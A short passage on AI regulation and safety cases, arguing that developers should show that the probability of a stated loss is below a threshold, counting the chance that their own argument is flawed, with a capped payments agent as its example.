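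A regulator could require developers to show that the chance of exceeding a stated loss is below a stated level, counting the chance that their own argument is wrong. Requiring proof that a harm is impossible would be pointless, because neither a loss record nor a safety argument can provide it. For an AI agent that makes payments, a limit on its total payments across all accounts and an independent check on that limit might be enough. The standard is much harder to meet for a system whose harm could spread without such a limit. A developer relying on a single safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can't show that the risk is below 1 in a million without also showing that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is below 1 in 1,000.
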